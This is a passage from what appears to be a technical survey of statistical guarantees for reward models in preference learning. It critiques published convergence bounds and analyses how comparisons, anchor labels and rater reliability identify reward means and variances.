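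The approximation part uses an existing result on ReLU networks. A network whose width depends only on d and β, and whose depth is about M·log M, can approximate the reward to within a constant times M^(−2β/d). Because the width doesn't depend on M, the number of parameters is proportional to the depth, so the stochastic part is about M/√n. The two parts are equal when M = n^(d/(2d+4β)), where both are of order n^(−β/(d+2β)).

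A small excess loss means only that the network predicts the labels well. To bound the error in the reward itself, Luo and colleagues assume that there are m possible responses, the same for every prompt, and that the spectral gap λ₂ of the comparison graph stays above a positive constant. Their theorem then reads, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖r̂ − r*‖² ≤ C/(γλ₂) · [ √m·(⌊β⌋+1)⁴·d^(⌊β⌋+1)·(log n)²·n^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ].

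Here γ is the smallest curvature of the loss over the allowed reward gaps, ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down, and C depends on the reward range. As in the lemma of Zhu and colleagues, the printed value of γ covers reward gaps only up to half the largest possible gap. For rewards between −2 and 2, the correct γ is about one sixth of the printed value.

The coverage assumption is demanding. Luo and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which judges compare the first with the second and the second with the third t times each, but the third with the fourth only once. As t grows, 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to n, so the bound gets worse with more data even though the excess loss still falls. The bound also gets worse with more responses. Since λ₂ is at most 2/(m − 1), going from two responses to ten raises the bound by a factor of at least 20, and the bound per response by a factor of at least 4.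 At β = 2 and d = 10, offsetting that factor of 4 takes about 17,000 times as much data.

The proof also treats each pair's share of all comparisons as its share at every prompt. Suppose judges compare only responses 1 and 2 on medical prompts, and only responses 2 and 3 on all others. The graph for the whole dataset is connected, but the labels give no information about response 3 on medical prompts. The theorem therefore requires good coverage for each kind of prompt. Language model responses are free text and rarely recur across prompts, so it is hard to say how the graph would be defined.

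The logarithm in the bound also matters. For β = 2 and d = 10, (log n)²·n^(−1/7) rises until n reaches about 1.2 million and then falls.

### Why the exponent is half of Stone's

At β = 2 and d = 10, the theorem gives a squared error of order n^(−1/7), while Stone's rate is n^(−2/7). Cutting the squared error tenfold takes 10⁷ times as much data at the theorem's rate and about 3,200 times as much at Stone's.

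Most of the gap comes from bounding the discrepancy over all networks in the class at once. The discrepancy can be large for networks far from the truth, but those networks fit badly and will not minimise the loss. For a network at distance ε from the truth, the two losses on any one record differ by at most about ε, so chance variation in the average difference is of order ε·√(c/n), where c is the logarithm of the covering number. Curvature makes the expected excess loss at least of order ε². Setting these equal gives ε² = c/n, whereas the uniform bound gives ε² = √(c/n). With c = 100 and a million comparisons, that is the difference between 0.0001 and 0.01. (The full proof for the mean and the variance works near the truth in this way.)

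The approximation step is also looser than it needs to be. Luo and colleagues bound the excess loss of the best network by a constant times its approximation error. But the expected loss is minimized at the true reward, where its gradient is zero, so the excess loss is only of the order of the squared error. With both changes, the two parts of the bound become M²/n and M^(−4β/d), the squares of what they were, and the same M balances them. A tighter analysis therefore gives Stone's exponent for the same network.

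Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects*, prove a bound of this better kind with the same formulas for width and depth. In their model, an item's score is a fixed number for that item plus a smooth function of its circumstances in a particular comparison. In tennis, the fixed number would be a player's ability, and the function would give the effect of age. For n comparisons among m items, the error of the estimated function is at most of order n^(−β/(2β+d)) + √(m/n), up to logarithms. The 2025 theorem has a similar exponent, but it bounds the squared error rather than the error itself.

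The second term is the error from estimating m separate abilities. It is the larger term when n is below about m^(1+2β/d). For 1,000 items, β = 2 and d = 10, that threshold is about 16,000 comparisons, where both terms are about 0.25. The theorem requires every item's circumstances to vary independently from one comparison to the next, so that the data can separate the effect of circumstances from ability. A player's age changes between matches, but a given response to a given prompt has the same features in every comparison. The result therefore fits reward models less well than it fits a leaderboard of language models, where the circumstances are features of the prompts.

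### Width and depth in an experiment

Luo and colleagues test the trade-off between the two kinds of error on simulated data. Each prompt is a point drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube and has two possible responses. Their rewards are 2·sin(4z) and −2·sin(4z), where z is a randomly weighted sum of the sines of the ten coordinates. They train networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeat each configuration 50 times. They measure regret, the true reward lost by picking the response with the higher estimated reward.

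Regret falls as the network grows, then rises again beyond a certain size. The exact width and depth hardly matter across a broad range in between, so a developer would not have to know β to choose a reasonable network. The same pattern holds under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, and for two other reward functions.

This supports the idea of a trade-off, but not the network sizes in the theorem. For this sample size and β = 2, the theorem's network would be about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep. Even with C = 1 and without the factors for curvature and coverage, the theorem's bound on the squared error would be over two million. The actual squared error cannot exceed 32 if the estimated rewards stay between −2 and 2 like the true ones.

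The experiment also does not test the effect of dimension, because the reward depends on the ten coordinates only through the single number z. This makes the problem much easier than estimating an arbitrary smooth function of ten inputs.

### Small networks on top of fixed embeddings

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) analyses a set-up closer to language models. It fits a network that maps a pretrained model's features, called an embedding, to a reward. The features are kept fixed and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Shared features matter in reward modelling because each response usually appears in a single comparison. By contrast, on one public leaderboard the paper describes, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons.

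They bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between true and estimated preference probabilities, with the logarithm of their ratio capped at a constant. Without the cap, a single pair on which the estimate wrongly excludes one outcome would make the divergence infinite. Up to logarithms and the depth of the network, the bound is of order

n^(−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+d)),

where α, between 0 and 1, describes how rarely the true probabilities come close to 0 or 1. At α = 1 this is Stone's rate. Their smoothness assumption already implies that the reward is bounded, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, so α = 1 is always available. The price is a constant that grows exponentially with the reward range.

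| Result | Quantity | Rate | Data for a tenfold cut at β = 2, d = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear reward | squared error | n^(−1) | 10 times as much |
| Luo and colleagues, deep network | squared error | n^(−β/(2β+d)) | 10 million times |
| Sun and colleagues, α = 0 | capped divergence | n^(−β/(β+d)) | 1 million times |
| Sun and colleagues, α = 1 | capped divergence | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | 3,200 times |
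| Luo, Fang and colleagues, smooth part | squared error | n^(−2β/(2β+d)) | 3,200 times |

Assuming that each response has its own reward improves the rate. The same network scores each response separately, so the rate depends on d, even though a comparison involves two embeddings of d numbers each. With d = 10, a network that took both embeddings at once and predicted the preference directly would have the exponent for 20 inputs, and would need a million times as much data to cut the error bound tenfold.

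Sun and colleagues need no graph of responses because one function scores all embeddings, including those from different prompts, but their guarantee covers only pairs like those in the data. As in the linear case, the bound on the reward gap is weak for pairs with very different rewards, and they conclude that judges should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. The theorem holds only for sufficiently large n and for sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, but developers normally train dense ones.

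### A bound that one can compute

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead bound the error in the network's parameters. They object that bounds based on covering numbers contain quantities nobody can calculate for a real reward model. Their proof follows the one for linear rewards, except that θ contains all d network parameters and the gradient of the predicted reward gap replaces the difference in features.

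The second derivative of the loss then has two parts. One is the average of the squared gradients, each multiplied by the curvature of the log-loss, as in the linear case. The other, which can be negative, is the average of the label residuals, each multiplied by the second derivative of the predicted gap. Zhu and colleagues bounded this second part by a constant, so their bound for nonlinear rewards doesn't tend to zero as n grows. Chen and colleagues observed that the residuals have mean zero at the true parameters, so the second part shrinks like 1/√n there. Away from the true parameters, it grows at most in proportion to the distance from them.

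This leads to an inequality for the size x of the parameter error, measured in the norm of the average squared gradients:

a₁x − a₂x² ≤ a₀.

The term a₀ is of order √(d/n), a₁ is close to the curvature of the log-loss for large n, and a₂ measures how nonlinear the network is. For a linear reward, a₂ = 0 and x ≤ a₀/a₁, as before. For a nonlinear reward, x is either below the smaller root of the quadratic, which tends to zero as n grows, or above the larger root, which does not. To exclude the second case, Chen and colleagues require all allowed parameter vectors to be shorter than some radius B. A second theorem replaces the unknown true parameters with the estimated ones, so one can calculate the bound given limits on the network's derivatives.

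The network must therefore be nearly linear over the whole range of allowed parameters. The theorem's constants determine how small that range has to be. The smallest eigenvalue of the average squared gradients is at most 4b₁²/d, where b₁ is the largest gradient of the reward with respect to the parameters, so the radius B must be below b₁/(2c₁d²), where c₁ is the largest single second derivative. For a network with 84 parameters, the size used in an experiment in the paper, this bound is 0.00007 if b₁ = c₁. The condition is less severe for wide networks, where b₁ can be much larger than c₁, but d² grows quickly too. If the radius were measured from a pretrained network instead of from zero, the condition would describe fine-tuning that hardly changes the weights, and the true reward would have to lie within that same small distance of the pretrained model.

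The theorem also requires the smallest eigenvalue to be positive. With n comparisons, the matrix of average squared gradients has rank at most n, so there must be at least as many comparisons as parameters. For a reward model with 7 billion parameters, this means 7 billion comparisons. In a ReLU network, even that would not be enough. One can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out of it without changing any reward, so the labels can never determine that direction and the eigenvalue is zero. (A constant added to the output has the same effect, and the network in the experiment has no such constant.)

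In that experiment, Chen and colleagues estimate the reward of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from comparisons generated with its known reward function. A model fitted to 100 comparisons predicts 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random comparisons raises this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raises it to 96.4%. The table gives one figure for each method and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how typical this large difference is.

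They don't report the value of the bound itself. For 84 parameters, 150 comparisons and a 5% failure probability, the bound is at least 110 in units of reward, whereas a reward gap of 5 already makes a preference almost certain. Reducing it to 0.1 would take more than 180 million comparisons in the most favourable case. The eigenvalue may still be a good guide to which comparisons to collect, but it has not yet led to an informative error bound for a network.

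### When the inputs are the features of a language model

The examples so far had ten inputs, but the feature list of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 entries. With β = 2, Stone's rate for the squared error is then n^(−1/1025), so doubling the data reduces the squared error by less than 0.07%. Reducing it tenfold would take 10^1025 times as much data, or 10^2050 times as much under the theorem of Luo and colleagues. If smoothness in all 4,096 features were the only thing known about the reward, no possible dataset would be large enough to estimate it.

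More smoothness would help in principle, but the reward would need about 2,048 bounded derivatives to get a squared error of order n^(−1/2), and the factor d^(⌊β⌋+1) in the theorem would then have more than 7,000 digits. Reward models do predict held-out preferences better than chance, so the rewards that developers estimate presumably have some simpler structure, for which there are several candidates.

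The simplest assumption is that the reward is linear, or close to linear, in the features of the pretrained model, which gives the rate d/n again. A weaker assumption is that the reward depends on only a few combinations of the features, as it depended on z in the experiment. If three combinations are enough, cutting the squared error tenfold takes about 56 times as much data at β = 2, although the data also have to determine which three they are. The reward could also be a sum of smooth functions of one feature each. Each function then has a squared error of order n^(−4/5), but the total error is the sum of 4,096 of these.

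The features of real text may also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than 4,096, and the rate can then depend on the dimension of the surface. Luo and colleagues cite work by Jiao and colleagues and by Havrilla and Liao on neural networks for such data. But one cannot simply put a smaller d into their own theorem, because it assumes that the inputs have a density over the whole d-dimensional cube, which rules out a thin surface. Luo, Fang and colleagues assume a density that is positive everywhere. A low-dimensional version needs a different approximation result and, for the second paper, a new argument for identifiability. It would also not cover responses whose features lie away from the surface.

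These guarantees assume that the reward is a smooth function of the features. Two answers to an arithmetic problem may differ in one digit and have almost the same features, though only one is right. A reward that separates them has to change steeply over a short distance, so its smoothness constant must be large. If the features are identical, no function of them can separate the answers, and collecting more comparisons won't help.

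Finally, fine-tuning does not generally produce the exact or near-exact minimiser that the theorems assume. Its result depends on the starting point, step size and stopping time, none of which appear in the bounds. Luo, Fang and colleagues describe their rates as a baseline for the best achievable accuracy, not as a guarantee for any training procedure. Early stopping may give a better reward model than the exact minimiser by preventing the network from fitting noise in the labels. Sun and colleagues include a term for imperfect training, but their theorem requires it to shrink as fast as the rest of the bound. In their proof, a training loss that stays 0.01 above its minimum adds 0.02 to the bound on the divergence. That addition alone allows a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in the preference probabilities, however many comparisons there are.

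## Why comparisons alone do not determine the variance

The theorems so far assume equal noise in the perceived value of every response, so a model can represent disagreement only as a small reward gap. The Gaussian reward model gives each response its own spread, which is meant to distinguish answers that everyone finds about equally good from answers that divide people. But comparisons contain little information about that spread.

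In the Gaussian reward model, the value of response y to prompt x comes from a normal distribution with mean r(x, y) and standard deviation s(x, y). The values of two responses are independent, so their difference is normal with mean r₁ − r₂ and variance s₁² + s₂², where r₁ is short for r(x, y₁) and so on. The judge prefers the first response when this difference is positive:

P(C = 1) = Φ( (r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²) ).

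Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) applied this idea to a single observer who judges every pair many times, so the spread was originally variation within one person, not disagreement between people. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone later compared Case III, where the spread differs between items, with Case V, where it is the same for all.

### Shifting and stretching the rewards

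Fang and colleagues point out two changes to r and s that leave every preference probability the same. One is to add a constant b to r, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The other is to multiply both r and s by a constant c > 0, which multiplies both the numerator, r₁ − r₂, and the denominator, √(s₁² + s₂²), by c. For example, a gap of 0.36 with standard deviations of 1 gives a preference probability of 60%, and so does a gap of 3.6 with standard deviations of 10.

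The Bradley–Terry model avoids the second problem only because it fixes the noise in advance. Statisticians do the same for Thurstone's model with equal variances. For example, *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets the standard deviation to 1. With unequal variances, one can still fix the units by convention. Gibson (1953) added equations for the origin and the unit of measurement to solve a version of Thurstone's model.

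For reward models, one origin and one unit are not enough. Fang and colleagues list only changes that use the same b and c everywhere, but the family is larger. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as it can in the Bradley–Terry model, and so can the scale. For any function b(x) and any positive function c(x), replacing

r(x, y) by b(x) + c(x)·r(x, y), and s(x, y) by c(x)·s(x, y),

changes none of the preference probabilities. The proof is the same as before, with x held fixed.

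Suppose two answers to a medical question have a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 0.5, while two poems have a gap of 4 and standard deviations of 2. In both cases 92.1% of judges prefer the better response. Preference data therefore can't show that people disagree more about the poems, which a developer might want to learn from the variance.

Assumptions about the features can shrink the family. If r and s depend only on a feature vector, and different prompts can produce the same vector, then b must take the same value at those prompts, and so must c. Restricting the class of functions can also rule out some choices of b(x) and c(x). But in both cases an assumption links the prompts, and no comparison in the data tests that assumption.

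Whether this matters depends on how one uses the estimate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited preferences suffice to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. Comparisons meet that standard for a policy that always picks the response with the highest mean, because a preference probability above 0.5 means a higher mean, so comparisons determine the ranking of the means at each prompt. A policy that avoids responses with a large spread also needs information about the spread, which this ranking does not provide.

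### Counting equations for one prompt

Suppose we know all m(m − 1)/2 preference probabilities exactly for one prompt with m responses. The model has m means and m standard deviations. Shifting all the means equally, or stretching the means and standard deviations by the same positive factor, does not change the probabilities, so we can fix two of these 2m numbers and have 2m − 2 left to determine.

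| Responses to the prompt | Preference probabilities | Free numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 |

With two or three responses there are too few equations, even after a convention has fixed the origin and the unit. Here are three descriptions of the same three responses:

| Response | First model: mean, variance | Second model: mean, variance | Third model: mean, variance |
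| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 1 | 1.2, 1.8 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 1.08 | 0, 1.08 |
| C | −1, 1 | −0.8, 0.2 | −1.2, 1.8 |

In all three models, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.760, B to C with probability 0.760, and A to C with probability 0.921. The best response is the most divisive in the second model and the least divisive in the third. If a cautious policy ranked responses by the value that 99% of people's valuations exceed, C would rank first in the second model and last in the third.

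With only two responses per prompt, comparisons do not constrain the variances. For any positive function s, setting each reward gap to Φ⁻¹(p)·√(s₁² + s₂²) reproduces the data perfectly, where p is the preference probability. More judges per pair would improve the estimate of p but provide no information about s.

Many preference datasets have this form. Of the four that Fang and colleagues use, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref store two responses per record. A network trained on such data will output variances, but they depend on how it generalises across prompts and on its starting point. The fourth dataset, PersonalLLM, has about eight responses per prompt and uses ten reward models as judges. Eight responses give 28 pairwise probabilities from which to estimate 14 free parameters. However, each probability is estimated from only ten votes, with a standard error of up to 0.16, and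 the training set is a subsample of at most 40,000 pairs, so it may not contain all the pairs for any one prompt.

Four responses give as many equations as free numbers. Taking derivatives shows that the six probabilities generally determine the six numbers, at least among nearby values. (Psychologists had data with many items and repeated judgements of each pair. Burros and Gibson (1954), in *A Solution for Case III of the Law of Comparative Judgment*, could therefore estimate unequal spreads from comparisons.)

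Even with many responses, comparisons sometimes fail to determine the variances. If all the means are equal, every preference probability is 0.5 whatever the variances are. A less obvious problem arises when the true variances are equal. If each response's variance changes from 1 to 1 + βr and its mean from r to r + βr²/4, for a small number β, the preference probabilities change only in proportion to β², for any number of responses, so the likelihood is almost flat in this direction.

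For example, let four responses have means −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 and variances of 1. With β = 0.4, the means become −1.275, −0.475, 0.525 and 1.725, and the variances become 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The largest variance is now four times the smallest, but the largest change in any preference probability is from 0.760 to 0.767. Separating those two values by two standard errors would take about 14,000 judgements of that pair of responses.

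If an estimate drifts in this direction, its spread rises or falls with its mean. Fang and colleagues find a strong correlation between the two when they train a Gaussian model on HelpSteer2 comparisons alone, and a weaker one when they add other labels. The drift may not fully explain the correlation, because the model computes the mean and the variance from the same features.

### Two anchor labels per response

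The missing information concerns single responses, so Fang and colleagues add labels on single responses. They fix two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and each response gets two anchor labels, which record whether its value is at least τ₁ and at least τ₂. One can think of them as a rating of bad, normal or good. Both labels refer to the same draw of the value, so a response can't pass the higher threshold and fail the lower one. (They generate these labels with other reward models and language models, which raises questions of its own.)

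Under the Gaussian model, the probability that the value reaches threshold τₖ is qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/s). Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ gives aₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ), and therefore two linear equations:

r − τ₁ = s·a₁ and r − τ₂ = s·a₂.

Subtracting the second from the first eliminates r, and the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(a₁ − a₂), r = τ₁ + s·a₁.

Since τ₁ < τ₂ and s > 0, a₁ is always greater than a₂, so the division is allowed. The argument applies to each response separately, so the functions q₁ and q₂ determine both r and s wherever the data contain responses.

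Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has r = 0.5 and s = 2. Its value reaches the lower threshold with probability Φ(0.75) = 0.773 and the upper one with probability Φ(−0.25) = 0.401. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these probabilities gives a₁ = 0.75 and a₂ = −0.25, so s = 2/(0.75 + 0.25) = 2 and r = −1 + 2 × 0.75 = 0.5.

In practice one has only estimates of these probabilities, and the spacing of the thresholds determines how much errors in the estimates matter. If the first probability is one percentage point too low and the second one point too high, the formula returns s = 2.12. With thresholds at −0.1 and 0.1, the same two errors would give s = 4.1, about twice the true value, because the two labels would nearly always agree. If the thresholds are too far out, almost every response gets the same label, a problem Fang and colleagues also note.

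The numbers −1 and 1 are a convention, and other numbers would put r and s on another scale. The anchors matter because the same two thresholds apply to every prompt. If people were stricter about medical answers than about poems, the thresholds would differ between prompts, and b(x) and c(x) would be free again.

### Are two anchors necessary?

Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors are sufficient but do not claim that they are necessary. One threshold is not enough, because it fixes the origin but not the unit, however many responses have a label for it. If τ is the only threshold, replacing r by τ + c(r − τ) and s by cs, for any c > 0, leaves (r − τ)/s unchanged, so the anchor and preference probabilities also stay the same.

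The second threshold is not necessary for every response, however, because comparisons can do part of the work. Take the response from the example, with r = 0.5 and s = 2, and another response to the same prompt with r = 0 and s = 1. For the threshold at −1, the anchor probabilities are 0.773 and 0.841, so r₁ = −1 + 0.75s₁ and r₂ = −1 + s₂. Judges prefer the first response with probability 0.588, which means that (r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²) = 0.224. Substituting the two expressions for the means gives an equation for t = s₁/s₂ alone:

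(0.75t − 1)/√(t² + 1) = 0.224.

Its only positive solution is t = 2. If we also know the probability 0.401 that the first response reaches the threshold at 1, we get s₁ = 2 as before, then s₂ = 1 and r₂ = 0. So three anchor probabilities and one comparison are enough here, while without the comparison we would need four anchor probabilities. The solution is unique whenever both means lie on the same side of the first threshold, but there can be two solutions when they lie on opposite sides.

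More responses reduce the need for anchors further. Where four or more responses already determine everything except the origin and the unit, two anchor probabilities for a single response per prompt determine both. This holds for exact probabilities, but the nearly flat direction shows that it may help little with a finite sample. Two anchors on every response are more robust, and the convergence rate that Fang and colleagues prove relies on them.

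The anchors identify r and s by themselves, but comparisons add information about correlation, which the Gaussian reward model assumes away. People who like one sarcastic answer probably like another, so the values they give to the two answers are not independent. The variance of the difference is then s₁² + s₂² minus twice the covariance. With a gap of 1 and standard deviations of 2, independent values give a preference probability of 0.638, whereas a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.868. With that correlation, a model that assumes independence cannot fit both the anchors and the comparisons exactly, so the joint fit is a trade-off between them.

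Without anchors, comparisons can't determine the correlations either. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) allow any covariance between the values of n items. They fix the origin and the unit by convention and prove that, for every n ≥ 3, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same preference probabilities for all pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 free numbers but only n(n − 1)/2 probabilities, so the shortfall is n − 2 and grows with the number of items. They also prove that choices of the best of three items determine the means and covariances, up to the origin and the unit. With two anchors, however, r and s are known for each response, and the preference probability for a pair then determines its covariance unless the means are equal.

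### Putting the variation in the rater

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, place the variation in the person who judges. Each response has a single reward, and a rater with known characteristics w, such as age or experience with language models, has a reliability κ(w) that multiplies it:

P(C = 1) = σ( κ(w)·[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] ).

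If every rater has reliability 1, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A rater with reliability 2 behaves as if every gap were twice as large, one with reliability 0 answers at random, and one with negative reliability tends to pick the worse response.

This model needs no labels on single responses, because different raters can judge the same pair. If 73.1% of one group and 88.1% of another prefer the first response, the logits are 1 and 2, so the second group is twice as reliable. One pair is enough to find this ratio, provided the two responses have different rewards. The comparisons still don't determine the unit of reward, since doubling all rewards and halving all reliabilities leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. But all prompts share the same unit, because the model assumes that reliability depends only on the rater. That assumption fails for a rater who knows a lot about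 medicine and little about poetry.

Liu, Lu and Sun fix the unit by setting the coefficient of ψ₀ to 1 in κ(w) = ψ₀(w) + γ·ψ(w), where ψ₀ and ψ are known features of the rater and γ is unknown. However, if ψ₀ is a weighted sum of the features in ψ, one can still rescale κ by changing γ. The condition they give for identifiability, that ψ₀ is not zero everywhere, is therefore too weak on its own. Their later assumption that the information matrix is invertible rules this case out.

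The reward is linear, θ·φ(x, y), so the log-loss contains the product of a function of γ and a function of θ. It is convex in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together. Their algorithm therefore takes a gradient step for θ with γ fixed, then a step for γ with the new θ, and repeats. (The printed update formulas leave out ψ₀, which the algorithm needs to fix the unit.) After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n,

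‖θ_T − θ*‖² + ‖γ_T − γ*‖² ≤ ρ^T·b² + c₁·log(1/δ)/((1 − ρ)n),

for some ρ below 1. The first term is the optimisation error, which the theorems on neural networks mostly leave aside. If ρ = 0.9, a hundred rounds reduce it by a factor of about 38,000. The second is the stochastic error, with the usual rate of 1/n for a squared error in a fixed number of dimensions. The theorem requires a starting point within a small distance b of the truth, a sufficiently large n, and only weak dependence between the errors in θ and γ. Nobody can check the first condition on real data.

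If the number of rounds grows fast enough relative to log n, the estimates are also asymptotically normal, with the same variance as the maximum likelihood estimate. This gives confidence intervals for the reward of each response. In simulations with five parameters, the 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values in 95.8% of cases at n = 200 and 95.2% at n = 600. Coverage for the reward at n = 200 was between 91.7% and 94.3%.

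Estimating the reliabilities makes the reward estimate less precise. Split the Fisher information into a block for θ, a block for γ and a block I_θγ that links them. The information left for θ is

I_θθ − I_θγ·I_γγ⁻¹·I_γθ,

and the variance of the estimated reward depends on the inverse of this matrix. The subtracted term is the information that goes into learning γ.

Suppose 1,000 raters judge one pair with a true gap of 1. Half belong to a baseline group with reliability 1, and the other half have an unknown reliability that is also 1. If we knew the second group's reliability, the standard error of the estimated gap would be 0.071. Since we don't, that group's labels serve only to estimate its reliability, and the standard error is 0.101, the same as with the 500 baseline raters alone.

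With many different pairs, the second group helps to show how large one gap is relative to another, and only the overall scale depends on the baseline group. If both groups judge the same mix of pairs, the extra variance that uncertainty about reliability adds for a new pair is proportional to the square of that pair's true gap. It is zero when the two responses are equally good and small when they are nearly so.

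Liu, Lu and Sun fit the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with 2,048 features for each response. Relative to the baseline groups, reliability was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 and 0.079 lower for people unsure whether they had used a language model directly. The intervals around these figures are about 0.01 to 0.02 wide, which is probably too narrow, because their calculation assumes the comparisons are independent although only 1,500 people supplied them, about 28 each.

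Calling κ "rationality", as they do, also overstates what the model can establish. A group whose tastes differ from the majority's gets a low estimate even if its members judge with perfect consistency. If half the raters love a joke and the other half hate it, this model can fit them with reliabilities of 1 and −1, whereas the Gaussian reward model would give the joke a large variance.

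## Deriving the rate for the mean and the variance together

The two anchor probabilities of a response determine its mean and standard deviation exactly, but nobody observes those probabilities. A dataset usually has one pair of anchor labels per response, so an estimate has to pool the labels of similar responses. Fang and colleagues prove how fast the estimate's error shrinks. Their proof combines the curvature argument for linear rewards with the covering argument for flexible ones, and it avoids the uniform bound that halved the exponent in the theorem on deep networks.

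### The estimator and the assumptions

The theorem represents each response by its feature vector u = ψ(x, y), which has d entries. The unknown functions are the mean r(u) and the logarithm of the standard deviation, g(u) = log s(u). Unlike s, the function g can take any real value, which suits the fitting method. An error of 0.1 in g means that s is off by about 10%.

The fitting method uses a sieve, a family of function spaces whose dimension K can grow with the sample size. For example, splines divide the feature space into cells and fit a polynomial in each, joined smoothly at the borders. K is then the number of free coefficients. Fang and colleagues use one K-dimensional space for r and another for g, and allow only functions with values between −B_Θ and B_Θ. If B_Θ = 1, the mean must lie between −1 and 1 and the standard deviation between 0.37 and 2.72.

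The estimate (r̂, ĝ) is the allowed pair of functions that minimises

(preference loss) + λ · (anchor loss).

The preference loss is the average log-loss over n_pref comparisons. If several people voted on a pair, the share of votes replaces the yes-or-no label. The anchor loss is the average log-loss over n_anc responses, each of which falls below both thresholds, between them or above both. The developer chooses the positive weight λ.

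The theorem assumes that the Gaussian reward model is correct, and that the records within each dataset are independent. It also assumes the following:

- The feature map ψ is fixed. The features lie in a bounded region, and their density there stays between two positive constants.
- The responses with anchor labels and the responses in the comparisons have the same distribution of features.
- The true functions r* and g* lie between −B and B for some B < B_Θ, and have smoothness α_r and α_g.
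- The sieve contains functions within a constant times K^(−α_r/d) of r* and K^(−α_g/d) of g*. The size of a function in the sieve is proportional to the length of its coefficient vector, up to constants that don't depend on K.

The theorem's largest departure from practice is its fixed feature map. In their language model experiments, Fang and colleagues train the network that produces the features along with the linear layers on top of it, and a final transformation keeps the variance positive. The theorem instead covers an estimator that uses fixed features and more flexible functions of them.

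Under these assumptions, for every t ≥ 1, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t),

‖r̂ − r*‖ + ‖ĝ − g*‖ ≤ C · [ √(1 + 1/λ) · (K^(−α_r/d) + K^(−α_g/d)) + (1/λ)·√((K + t)/n_pref) + √((K + t)/n_anc) ].

Both norms are root-mean-square errors over the distribution of features, and C depends only on B_Θ and the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. A failure probability of 5% corresponds to t = ln 40 ≈ 3.7. The part with K^(−α/d) is the approximation error, and the two square roots make up the stochastic error.

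### Curvature from the anchors

Because r and g are bounded, no response passes or fails a threshold with certainty. The anchor probability for threshold τₖ is Φ(aₖ), where aₖ = (r − τₖ)/s. The size of aₖ is at most M = e^(B_Θ)·(B_Θ + τ_max), where τ_max is the larger of |τ₁| and |τ₂|. For B_Θ = 1 and thresholds at −1 and 1, M is 5.44. The corresponding limit for a comparison is √2·B_Θ·e^(B_Θ), which is 3.84 when B_Θ = 1, so preference probabilities then lie between 0.00006 and 0.99994. The later steps require the log-loss to have a bounded slope, which it does because the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

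Suppose a candidate (r, g) replaces the true functions. The expected anchor loss then rises by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the candidate probabilities of the three anchor outcomes. Pinsker's inequality bounds this divergence from below by half the squared total difference in probabilities. At each u, the divergence is therefore at least

½·[ (q₁ − q₁*)² + (q₂ − q₂*)² ],

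where qₖ is the candidate's probability of reaching threshold τₖ and qₖ* the true one.

The proof then runs the identification argument backwards, keeping track of how much each step can magnify an error. Going from qₖ to aₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ) magnifies it by at most 1/φ(M), where φ is the density of the standard normal. Going from a₁ and a₂ to r and g uses the closed-form solution, in which the difference a₁ − a₂ is the denominator. This difference equals (τ₂ − τ₁)/s, so it is at least δ = (τ₂ − τ₁)·e^(−B_Θ), and the magnification is at most L, with

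L² = 2·((τ₂ − τ₁)M/δ²)² + 2/δ².

Putting the steps together and averaging over u gives

excess anchor loss ≥ c · ( ‖r − r*‖² + ‖g − g*‖² ), with c = φ(M)²/(2L²).

This is quadratic curvature, and it holds over the whole allowed class, not only close to the truth.

Fang and colleagues use only one property of the preference loss, which is that its expected value is lowest at the truth, so the excess over that minimum can't be negative. The joint loss therefore has curvature λc, all of it from the anchors. The preference loss can't have positive curvature in every direction, because shifting r, or scaling r and s together, leaves it unchanged.

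They also prove the reverse bound, that the expected excess loss is at most a constant times the squared distance from the truth. This is the tighter approximation step that the theorem on deep networks lacks.

### Noise on a shell around the truth

The estimate minimises the loss on the sample, while the curvature is a property of the expected loss. The theorem on deep networks relates the two losses through the largest discrepancy between them over the whole function class. Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, call this kind of bound pessimistic and describe the remedy, localisation, which bounds the discrepancy separately for functions near the truth.

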